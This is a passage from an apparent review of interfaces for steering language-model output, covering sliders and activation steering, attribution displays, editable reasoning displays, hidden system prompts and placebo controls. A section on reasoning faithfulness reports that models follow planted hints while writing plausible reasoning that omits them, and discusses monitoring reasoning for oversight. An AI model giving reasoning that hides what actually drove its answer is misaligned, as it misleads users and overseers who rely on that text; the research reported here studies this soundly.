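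The rating rose by 2.17 points and the score by 0.30, but the scales are too different to compare point for point. Over three versions, a participant had 12 preferences to meet, and missed about two with chat and about one with the widgets. The score could have risen by at most 0.69, so the widgets achieved a bit over 40% of the possible improvement. The rating rose by about 74% of what was possible, though the last point on a rating scale may be harder or easier to gain than the first. Someone who read only the ratings would probably expect the widgets to have met more than one extra preference in twelve.

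The ratings may also reflect real benefits that the score doesn't measure. Participants could return to any earlier version, ask the tool to suggest preferences, and click a widget to highlight the words it had supposedly influenced. A writer who reaches the same text with fewer failed attempts has good reason to feel more in control. Some of the increase may come just from having more controls on the screen, but only a comparison with placebo controls could show this.

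The higher scores also can't be attributed entirely to the sliders, because chat users added instructions turn by turn, while slider users kept one tidy prompt and generated each version from it. A better test of the steering method would keep the whole interface but have the sliders insert "formality: 5/7" into the prompt.

Participants found sliders the most useful of the widgets. Sliders accounted for 659 of 769 adjustments, and about half of the sliders controlled tone. However, one participant had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before the middle of the range made sense to them. What users learn through this trial and error may not carry over to the next prompt, where the same word can have a different effect.

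### DimSteer: sliders from the model's own variation

To help writers who don't yet know what to change, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, look at how a model's answers to a prompt already vary and turn the main differences into sliders. The process has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 answers to the user's prompt at a temperature of 0.9.
2. **Record.** For each answer, the software takes the model's activations at layer 21 and averages them over all the tokens. Each answer is now one long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
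3. **Find directions.** A standard method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the 30 points spread out most. It then finds the next widest direction at right angles to it, and then a third.
4. **Label.** A second model, Llama 3 8B, reads three answers from each end of a direction, names the difference in one or two words, and decides which end has more of it. The software drops sliders whose names are nearly the same.
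5. **Steer.** When the user moves a slider, the model writes the text again while the software pushes its activations in that direction.

The last step uses this formula for each new token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here h is the model's state at layer 21 and ‖h‖ is its length. Each v is one of the directions, scaled to a length of 1, and each α is a slider setting between −1.5 and 1.5. At either end of a slider's range, the software adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the state. Mallavarapu and Gu chose this limit by checking that texts stayed fluent and on task.

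DimSteer's sliders were "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone" for a message celebrating a successful launch, and "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere" for a description of a night market. The sliders' directions are at right angles, but their names overlap, and a writer could easily expect all three night-market sliders to do the same thing. The analysis finds whatever varies most, which need not be a single quality, and a small model infers the name from six examples.

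In an earlier test of the same method, eight people looked at 20 prompts and asked for the style sliders they wanted. About 73% of the directions the software found matched a request, but they covered only 44% of the requests. The test used two directions per prompt, which limited the possible coverage to about 52%. Users who want a slider that isn't offered can type its name. DimSteer then has the model write answers with and without that quality, and uses the difference between their average activations as the new direction.

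### Less effort, but not clearly more control

Sixteen people revised five drafts with DimSteer's sliders and the same five by typing instructions, in varying order. Both conditions used the same model. The full tool also accepts typed instructions, but during the slider tasks participants had to rely on the sliders, including any they added themselves.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
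| Average time per task (minutes) | 5.72 | 3.22 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with it (people) | 7 | 9 |
| Would rather use it for their own writing (people) | 8 | 8 |

Every participant was faster with the sliders, and the saving in time and effort was large. But participants worked until they were satisfied, and with only one to three ready-made sliders, they had fewer things to try. The study found no reliable difference in perceived success, but it can't show that the texts were equally good, because it had only 16 participants and nobody scored the finished texts.

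All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable and was glad to find a slider called "Dissonance", saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". This is the kind of help people need to cross the gulf of envisioning. The size of the benefit is less certain, because people can misjudge what they would have thought of. In a small follow-up, eight other people looked at the sliders' names and said they would have thought of 52% of them.

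The follow-up also compared DimSteer's names with three that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested when simply asked for useful controls. People found 81% of DimSteer's names useful and 84% of Luna's. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 choices, and more of its useful names were unexpected. Still, asking a strong model for ideas may provide much of the same inspiration without analyzing activations. People judged only the names and didn't try the sliders.

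DimSteer's participants were split over control, whereas Malleable Prompting received high ratings. This may be because Malleable Prompting's users chose what to control by picking phrases from their own prompts, and could edit the rest, while DimSteer's participants mostly worked with what the software had found. One DimSteer participant who preferred typing wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want."

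Malleable Prompting runs on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and DimSteer on one with 4 billion. Both need access to a model's full token probabilities or its activations, which companies generally don't provide for their strongest models. Each study used the same small model for its chat condition, which made the comparison between interfaces fair. But the participant who asked for half the length and got a fifth of it was using an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might have come closer. Neither study shows whether a writer would do better with a fine slider on a small model or with written instructions to a much stronger one.

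### Sliders for known preferences

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, used activation steering for a narrower purpose. They prepared directions for preferences such as budget versus luxury, and put a slider below a chat with the open model Gemma 2 9B. In a second version, users repeatedly chose between pairs of answers to determine the setting. A third version adjusted the setting automatically when users complained. Fourteen people rated their preferences from 1 to 10, then used all three versions and a chat without steering for tasks such as choosing gifts.

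The researchers measured the results by comparing the chatbot's answers with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. The correlation between the answers and people's stated preferences was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.26 with the automatic version and 0.11 with chat alone. Yet ratings of control didn't differ significantly between the versions. Measured control seems to have improved without a clear change in perceived control, although 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate change.

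Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline was weak. If a participant never mentioned price, the plain chatbot had no information about their price preference. The result for paired choices also needs careful interpretation, because the setting that the software reached had almost no correlation with the answers (0.04). One participant's setting ended up far towards budget, so they had to keep typing requests for luxury options. Some of the good match in that version therefore probably came from typed requests rather than the setting.

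### Controls that change more than their label says

DimSteer's 16 participants gave mixed ratings when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. The median was 4.5 out of 7, which was not reliably above neutral. Thirteen participants used a view that marks the differences between versions, and other studies suggest that users have reason to check for unintended changes.

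Even a single word in a prompt can have side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 style words on eight models, using instructions such as "Please be friendly". They kept the replies to similar lengths and had a model judge compare each with a neutral reply. In everyday conversations, asking for "friendly" made replies seem less professional in six of the eight models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional in 37.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. More than half of all pairs of different style words showed a reliable shift of at least 10 percentage points from 50%.

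People who write in a friendlier way often sound less professional too, so no control could completely separate friendliness from professionalism. Cho and colleagues tried to restore the quality lost when a user asked for a particular style, using extra instructions, activation steering and two kinds of further training. These methods often helped, but they commonly weakened the requested style.

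Activation steering has similar problems. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a model judge score 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The typical side effect was small, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the largest exceeded one point on one model. Most of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. A slider for "initiative" may therefore also make explanations longer and answers more structured.

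Side effects between two behaviours aren't always mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour reliably affected the other, one effect was an increase and the other a decrease. A designer therefore can't predict side effects just by measuring how similar two steering directions are, because the similarity is the same whichever one is used. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects.

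Ong and colleagues found a better way to forecast these side effects. They used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer carries through to later layers, and how each behaviour shows up there. For the major side effects they flagged, the method correctly predicted 68% to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. A tool could use such forecasts to warn, for example, that a concision slider will probably make the text sound less expert. The warnings would still be wrong a fifth to a third of the time, so users would also need to check the text.

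### When a sentence works better

Many changes can't be placed on a scale. A writer can more easily type that a meeting has moved to Thursday, or that the second example should be cut because a client dislikes it, than find a control for either change. Mallavarapu and Gu recommend language for changes to structure, facts or individual details, and sliders for matters of degree. Several of their participants asked for both in one interface.

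Setting up widgets also takes time. Eight of the 12 participants in the Malleable Prompting study said they would often prefer plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Four pointed out that they could sometimes delete a phrase from the prompt to get the same effect as a switch. In a two-week trial of PromptCanvas, one participant found widgets unnecessary for short replies but valuable for full emails and creative writing.

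People who have both widgets and a text prompt tend to use them for different tasks. In the Malleable Prompting study, five participants typed what they wanted into the prompt when no widget covered it. One PromptCanvas user settled on widgets for the contents of a story and prompts for editorial decisions. They added a new character with a widget, then typed an instruction to move the character's introduction elsewhere.

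## Displays that claim to show what caused an output

Someone who combines sliders, menus and typed instructions can soon have a dozen inputs, any of which might have caused a bad sentence. Some tools are designed to show which one did, either with attribution displays or by showing the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both can help the user decide what to change next, but neither necessarily shows the real cause.

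### Removal, Shapley values and gradients

The simplest attribution method is removal. The software deletes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes, ideally averaging over several runs. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply to a customer and includes two instructions about length. With invented averages:

| Instructions in the prompt | Average length of reply |
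|---|---|
| Neither | 200 words |
| "Be brief" only | 45 words |
| "At most 50 words" only | 45 words |
| Both | 45 words |

Removing either instruction alone from the full prompt changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though together they shorten the reply by 155 words. A user who trusts these scores and deletes both instructions will get a 200-word reply.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging over combinations. Imagine adding the instructions to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order. Each instruction gets credit for whatever changes when it goes in, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. If "be brief" goes in first, it cuts 155 words, and if it goes in second, it cuts none. Its average is 77.5 words, and so is the other instruction's, so each gets half of the credit. For part i of a prompt with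 n parts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts other than i. Here v(S) is the result with only the parts in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those parts come before i.

Shapley values can be hard to act on because they can split credit evenly between two instructions whether one is unnecessary or both are essential. If "be brief" and a second instruction each shorten the output as much alone as they do together, each gets half of the credit, but deleting "be brief" would undo none of the shortening. The instruction "use the template below" and the template itself also get half each if neither has any effect without the other, although deleting either would undo the whole effect. Removing each part separately distinguishes these cases, because it gives each part zero credit in the first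 and full credit in the second.

The number of combinations also doubles with each added part, from 1,024 for ten parts to more than a million for twenty. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) therefore estimates the values from a random sample of combinations. It scores each output by its similarity to the full prompt's output, whereas *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) scores accuracy on a set of test questions. If deleting a greeting changes the wording of the answers but not their accuracy, the greeting gets credit under the similarity score but not under the accuracy score.

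Gradient methods leave the prompt intact and calculate how strongly the probability of the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token. One calculation covers every token, so these methods need much less computation than testing combinations, but they require access to the model's internals. They also measure the effect of tiny changes, while users delete or replace whole phrases. When the prompt contains both length instructions, the gradients for both could be small because the model is already writing short replies.

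*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of this kind from Google. The tool adds up the scores of single tokens into scores for words, sentences or paragraphs, which makes long prompts manageable. The user can then edit a highlighted part and run the prompt again, as a removal test that checks the highlight.

### Malleable Prompting's highlights

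In Malleable Prompting, clicking a widget highlights the words it is supposed to have influenced. For menus and number steppers, GPT-5.3 reads the output and picks out the words that match the chosen value. Those highlights are one model's reading of another model's text. For sliders and switches, the software calculates a ratio for each token:

probability with all the controls as set / probability with this one control at zero

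A token counts as encouraged (green) if the ratio is above 1.1, discouraged (red) if it is below 0.9, and neutral in between. The software already has the numbers it needs, so this takes no extra runs of the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a Shapley attribution, but it removes each control once instead of trying every combination, so it can miss redundant controls. Suppose a token has a 50% probability without two sliders, and each slider multiplies its odds by 50. The probability is 98% with one slider and 99.96% with both. Removing either slider changes the probability by a factor of only 1.02, so the token stays neutral for both, even though together they double its probability.

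To test the highlights, Zhang and colleagues generated texts with the sliders at level 5 out of 7. They moved one slider to level 7, 3 or 1 and recalculated the probability of each token in the same text. Then they checked whether the probability had moved in the direction the highlight implied:

| Tokens | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| All highlighted tokens | 81.4% |
| Encouraged (green) only | 85.1% |
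| Discouraged (red) only | 58.1% |
| Neutral tokens | 67.2% |
| Highlighted tokens, when a different slider moved | 60.8% |

The highlights carry information specific to the slider, but the red ones did worse than no highlight at all. They barely affect the overall average of 81.4% because about 86% of the highlighted tokens must have been green to produce it.

Some of the agreement also follows from the formula. As a slider goes up, a token's probability may rise and then fall, as other tokens overtake it, but it can't fall and then rise. A green token is more probable at its current setting than at zero, so it must be less probable at any setting below zero than at zero. If the levels meant the same as in the researchers' calibration test, levels 1 and 3 were below zero, and a green highlight could not be wrong on the moves to those levels. Assuming the three moves counted equally, a score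 of 85.1% would mean only about 55% on the third move, which was turning the slider up. The finished slider has no settings below zero, and someone who wants a funnier text will turn it up.

Recalculating probabilities for the same text is also easier than predicting what a user will see after moving a slider, which produces a new text that may not contain the highlighted word. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the highlights "post-hoc indicators rather than causal explanations". Their participants rated their understanding of how changes to the prompt affected the output at 6.25 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for chat, but nobody checked whether they were right. The highlights did help one participant notice a conflict between two of their goals, emphasising contributions and staying factually accurate.

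### Reasoning as a tree or a graph

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run to hundreds of steps. It differs from the intermediate text in a chain of prompts because the model writes it in one go and nobody has laid out the steps beforehand.

Several interfaces make a model's reasoning easier to read or change. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, which breaks the reasoning into a tree whose parts users can add, edit, delete or regenerate. *Vis-CoT* (2025) draws a graph in which users can flag a step, remove it or attach a new one. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks wrong steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares plain text with highlighted segments, code-like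 steps and a graph of the same reasoning.

Such displays may well help people check whether an argument is sound. A reader can see that a solution multiplies the wrong two numbers without knowing how the model reached its answer. Explaining why the model gave that answer is harder, because the arrows then have to match what the model actually used.

Readers are poor at judging from a model's reasoning text which earlier sentences influenced a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B had written for simple maths problems. For each of 50 target sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed,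 the most common answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

The redundant-instruction problem applies here too, because the distance was also in the question and the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence. Participants who chose that sentence may have been right that the model normally uses it. The target can also change just because the model starts its next thought differently, with no effect on the answer. The study is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand what the model relies on, but much better evidence that they can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, which someone pruning a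 graph needs to know.

### How much of the reasoning affects the answer

Another way to test written reasoning is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as an expert's opinion. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often follow such hints and then write a plausible argument that doesn't mention them. They also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the text. Models trained to reason may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three of them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

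Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step affects a model's answer. They have the model finish its answer 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences look equally important on the page. The first mentions a possible error in how the problem was set up, and it has no effect on how often the model reaches its original answer. The later one mentions a possible error in the position of one point, and it raises that rate from about 52% to 94%.

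In Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to maths problems, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed that chance by more than 10 points. The other steps may still matter, because a step that the model would nearly always write in some form scores zero even if the answer depends on it. Model judges that read the text were bad at finding the important steps, and the best of four scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot with wrong answers but much less with correct ones.

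Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave the same small model, now in its reasoning mode, 100 stories about people's behaviour and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had at least one step that measurably affected the verdict. With a hint, which the model followed 95% of the time, only 15% did. In most hinted cases, a graph of the reasoning would have shown an argument that made no measurable difference to the verdict.

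Other experiments suggest the same thing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single reasoning step rarely has a meaningful effect, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that cutting off the reasoning preserved or improved accuracy more often when the cut came at a step that seemed to follow the model settling on an answer.

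The text can still be useful for spotting problems. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a case study in which a monitoring model could identify which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A display can flag a problem without identifying its cause, but one that draws arrows between causes and effects has to identify the cause correctly.

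### What happens when a user edits a step

When users correct a step in an editable display, they expect the answer to change accordingly, and on a simple task it usually does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about invented names and had it follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing down each step. When they replaced the name in one step, in 88.2% of cases the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

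They also replaced the model's activations at that step without changing the text. This worked 76.9% of the time, and they conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. The gap may be partly technical, since the same kind of swap in the original facts worked only 83% of the time. For someone using an editable display, the 88.2% figure for text edits is more relevant, because the display lets them edit text. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, followed text edits only 67.6% of the time.

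The results are worse when the model has another route to the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, had 12 models fill in something like a checklist before giving a verdict. The tasks were ones where the checklist fully determines the verdict, as when a chemistry grade is the sum of the points on a rubric. The researchers then edited the checklist and asked for a new verdict. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the checklist for the two largest models:

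| Task (what the researchers edited) | Qwen3 235B, before edit | After edit | Llama 3.1 70B, before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry (rubric) | 83 | 83 | 70 | 77 |
| Checking facts (answers to sub-questions) | 45 | 12 | 81 | 74 |
| Checking claims about tables (query) | 66 | 77 | 47 | 64 |
| Predicting a program's output (trace of its steps) | 74 | 17 | 60 | 47 |

A model needs the rubric to work out a grade, but it can predict a program's output directly from the code. Qwen3 235B seems to have done that, so its trace looked like the basis of the answer until someone edited the trace. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that were consistent both before and after the edit was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower, over all 12 models, than the share consistent before it.

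Ignoring an edit is sometimes right, because many of these edits were deliberately wrong, and a model that ignores a false trace and reads the code gives the correct output. But a teacher who overrules one item on a rubric expects the grade to change. Models also tended to follow wrong edits more often than corrections, which is unfortunate because users mostly make corrections. The corrected cases may have been harder, since the model had already got them wrong.

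Telling models more firmly to follow the edited checklist had inconsistent effects. Having the model pass the checklist to a small program that computed the verdict nearly closed the gap, leaving it below 3 points in most of those tests. If a program adds up the rubric, the displayed rubric accurately shows where the grade came from.

Models trained to reason at length may also undo an edit. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine such models by inserting wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into their reasoning on problems that all of them could solve. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." This is good for accuracy, but a model may also reverse an assumption that a user changed on purpose.

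Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning did the most consistent damage. The researchers think this happened because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt and the models then continued in the same confident style. This could be a problem for displays that condense reasoning into boxes, if the software sends the condensed version back to the model.

### What a transparent display has to do

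A display should count as transparent only if it helps a user predict the effect of a new edit. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the result of an edit, one group with the display and another without it. A third group could see randomly placed highlights, to check whether the real ones improve predictions or only look informative.

Most versions of this test so far use a model as the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions:

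| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Highlighting single words was practically useless here, which fits with three participants in the Malleable Prompting study wanting coarser highlights. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2, so most of the gain probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. The test changed the question instead of the prompt's instructions, so it is only a rough guide to how well a prompting tool would do.

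Results conflict on whether models' explanations of their own behaviour help to predict that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations helped to predict answers to changed inputs for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that they helped none of its five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The papers used different tasks, which may account for the disagreement. People may react differently from models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both by asking for predictions before and after they see the explanation.

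The two length instructions show how hard the standard is to meet. A user might want to know what happens after deleting one or both of them. Removal scores of zero correctly predict that deleting one won't change the reply's length, but wrongly suggest the same for deleting both. An even Shapley split shows that the instructions matter together, but wrongly suggests that deleting one will lengthen the reply. The four-row table of average lengths gives the result in both cases. For a handful of instructions, a tool could run the edits a user is most likely to make and show the results.

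## How a steering interface can hide the cause of a failure

A landlord wants to give her tenants a short guide to a portable heater. She pastes the manual into a summarizing tool, and the first summary includes the warning not to plug the heater into an extension lead. She moves a "conciseness" slider from 3 to 6 out of 7 and gets a shorter summary without the warning. She will probably blame the slider, since it is the only thing she changed.

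### One missing warning, five possible causes

Suppose that this invented tool works in two steps. One model call lists the manual's key points, and a second turns the list into a summary. The tool also adds instructions of its own, which the landlord can't see. At least five things could have removed the warning:

| Possible cause | What the screen shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect of the slider | The new setting and a shorter text | Run the old and new settings many times each |
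| Text that the tool added | Nothing | Read the full text sent to the model, delete the suspect line and rerun |
| The earlier step | Nothing, unless the tool displays the list of key points | Look for the warning in the list; if it isn't there, add it and rerun the second step |
| An unlucky sample | One summary, with no sign that others were possible | Rerun at the same setting |
| A limit of the model | A fluent summary | Ask the model directly, several times, to list every warning in the manual |

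The screen makes the slider look like the cause of the failure and shows little sign of the other four possible causes. Attribution highlights wouldn't help, because they colour only words in the output, and the warning is missing from it.

Repeated runs should come first, because the other tests are hard to interpret without them. If the model leaves out the warning 30% of the time whatever the setting, the landlord has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing it in the first summary and not in the second. Suppose she instead runs each setting ten times, and the warning is missing once at 3 and eight times at 6. If the slider made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A limit of the model is also an unlikely cause, since the model included the warning in nine of the ten runs at 3.

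It doesn't follow that the slider is the only cause. The tool's hidden instructions might include "Use at most four points". These are invented rates at which the warning goes missing:

| | Conciseness 3 | Conciseness 6 |
|---|---|---|
| With the hidden limit | 10% | 80% |
| Without it | 10% | 10% |

Either lowering the slider or deleting the hidden line that sets the limit would solve the problem, so both are equally causes of the failure. The landlord can discover only the slider's role. The tool's developer could fix the problem for everyone by deleting the line, but will hear only that the slider is too strong.

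The slider can also cause the failure through the earlier step. If the tool sends the slider's value to both steps, a high setting may shorten the list of key points before the second step begins. To check, the landlord could keep the list from setting 3 and run only the second step at setting 6. If the warning appears in the result, the first step dropped it at the higher setting.

Moving the slider back may not restore the warning either. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, and that the strength of this effect varies by model, release and system prompt. If the tool includes the previous summary in each new request, the model may keep omitting the same information.

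### Text the user never sees

Hidden text comes from several places. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which the model should put ahead of the user's requests. A default template is the wording that a tool wraps around the user's input, as PromptCanvas does with the titles and values of its widgets. An automatic rewrite replaces the user's request before the model receives it. For example, software might turn "Summarise this manual" into "Summarise the product's main features in a friendly tone". If the manual warns against using extension leads, a model that follows the second request correctly may leave the warning out because it isn't a feature.

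A system prompt may well contain instructions that compete with a conciseness slider. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from companies and public collections, including leaked prompts, and found that instructions about tone and answer structure were one of seven common topics. Nine prompts that Anthropic had published averaged almost 12,000 characters. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and some tell the model to refuse requests to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may therefore mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model.

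Hidden text can also change while the screen stays the same. In July 2025, xAI edited the published prompt of its Grok chatbot on the 9th, 12th and 15th. The edits included adding and removing lines on politically incorrect claims. Someone who sent Grok the same question on each of those days could have received different answers because the prompt had changed.

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that 79% wanted some influence over system prompts and 89% wanted some transparency about them. Only 8% wanted to edit the prompts without restriction, while others preferred to set preferences or choose among presets. Some wanted to see the prompt when something went wrong. One participant described getting "curious about the system prompt limiting the AI" when it refused harmless requests.

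Nine in ten participants used AI at least weekly, and all of them had just read examples of system prompts, so the general public might care less. The survey measured what people want, not whether they could find the cause of a failure by reading 12,000 characters of instructions.

### What one answer hides

A single answer doesn't show how much the next one would differ. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether showing several answers changes how people see a model. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all graduate students, each got one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to balance work and life. Everyone saw three versions of GPT-4's output: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching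 colours. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last. After each version they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

The researchers found no significant effect on any of the three. With four or five people per question, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average effect may also be small even if the display works well. Trust should rise when the ten answers agree and fall when they conflict, so these changes may cancel out when the questions are pooled. The study also didn't check whether people accepted wrong answers less often, which would have measured reliance directly.

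In interviews, several participants judged the model by whether its answers agreed, some trusting it less when they conflicted and others trusting it more when they matched. One who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw ten consistent answers about Jupiter, said of such cases, "I wouldn't even check Google". But one participant took the variety in the lightbulb answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable, so seeing varied answers can also mislead people about what a model knows.

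The logic puzzle shows the danger of trusting the majority answer. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa must be the one with an older brother. Of the ten answers in the researchers' illustration, eight begin by naming Keira, although two of those later name Clarissa too. Someone who counted only the opening sentences would have been fairly confident in the wrong answer.

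### Checking agreement claim by claim

Reading ten long answers is hard work. When Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024), in *RELIC*, watched five people compare answers from an ordinary interface, nobody generated more than five per question, and one said that even with ten they would read only three. Their tool, RELIC, does the comparison in four steps:

1. The model writes one main answer and a set of others to the same prompt.
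2. Software breaks the main answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is a footballer".
3. A second model judges whether each of the other answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Blue and orange bars in the text show the support and the contradictions.
4. When the user clicks a word, the software forms a question from it, such as "What is Rodrigo's profession?", and lists the alternatives from the other answers.

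Users can also edit the text and have RELIC check it again. Ten people used it to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. Some made doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. One changed "2007" to "2000s" because the answers gave different years, all after 2000. Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it. The study had no comparison interface, so it can't show whether participants corrected more errors than they would have by rereading the text or searching the web.

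All ten said they never ask an ordinary chat tool the same question several times to compare the answers. This suggests that most people will see how answers vary only if the interface shows them several.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that answers can agree and still be wrong, as with ScatterShot's agreement test. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue", but editing text until the bars turn blue only makes it match the model's most common answer. Such agreement may easily reassure people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent than to whether they were correct.

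RELIC also wouldn't catch the landlord's problem, because it checks the claims in the main answer and the warning isn't one of them. A tool for summaries would need to list the claims that most of the other answers make but the main one lacks. That would reveal a warning left out by chance, but not one that a hidden instruction removes from every summary.

### Placebo sliders

People may trust a control partly because it is there. In the best-known test, *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with controls over which posts they saw. In one version, the popularity slider shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, by about one point on a seven-point scale, whether or not the controls worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the control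 was random. The landlord might likewise think she had pushed the slider too far and not suspect the template.

A later and larger test by a team that included Vaccaro, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 US adults browsed a feed for one minute with no control, a working slider, a placebo slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Average satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale between any two conditions. One reason is that fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

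Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people more posts to read, which was a real benefit. Their own feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find more posts without using the slider.

Prompting tools have the same complication in a stronger form, because moving a slider usually produces a new draft. Suppose each draft has a 40% chance of satisfying the user. Someone who gets three drafts by moving a slider whose setting has no effect has a 78% chance of liking at least one. The slider would seem to work, and the finished text would in fact be better than the first draft. A fair placebo test would therefore give the comparison group a button that reruns the prompt.

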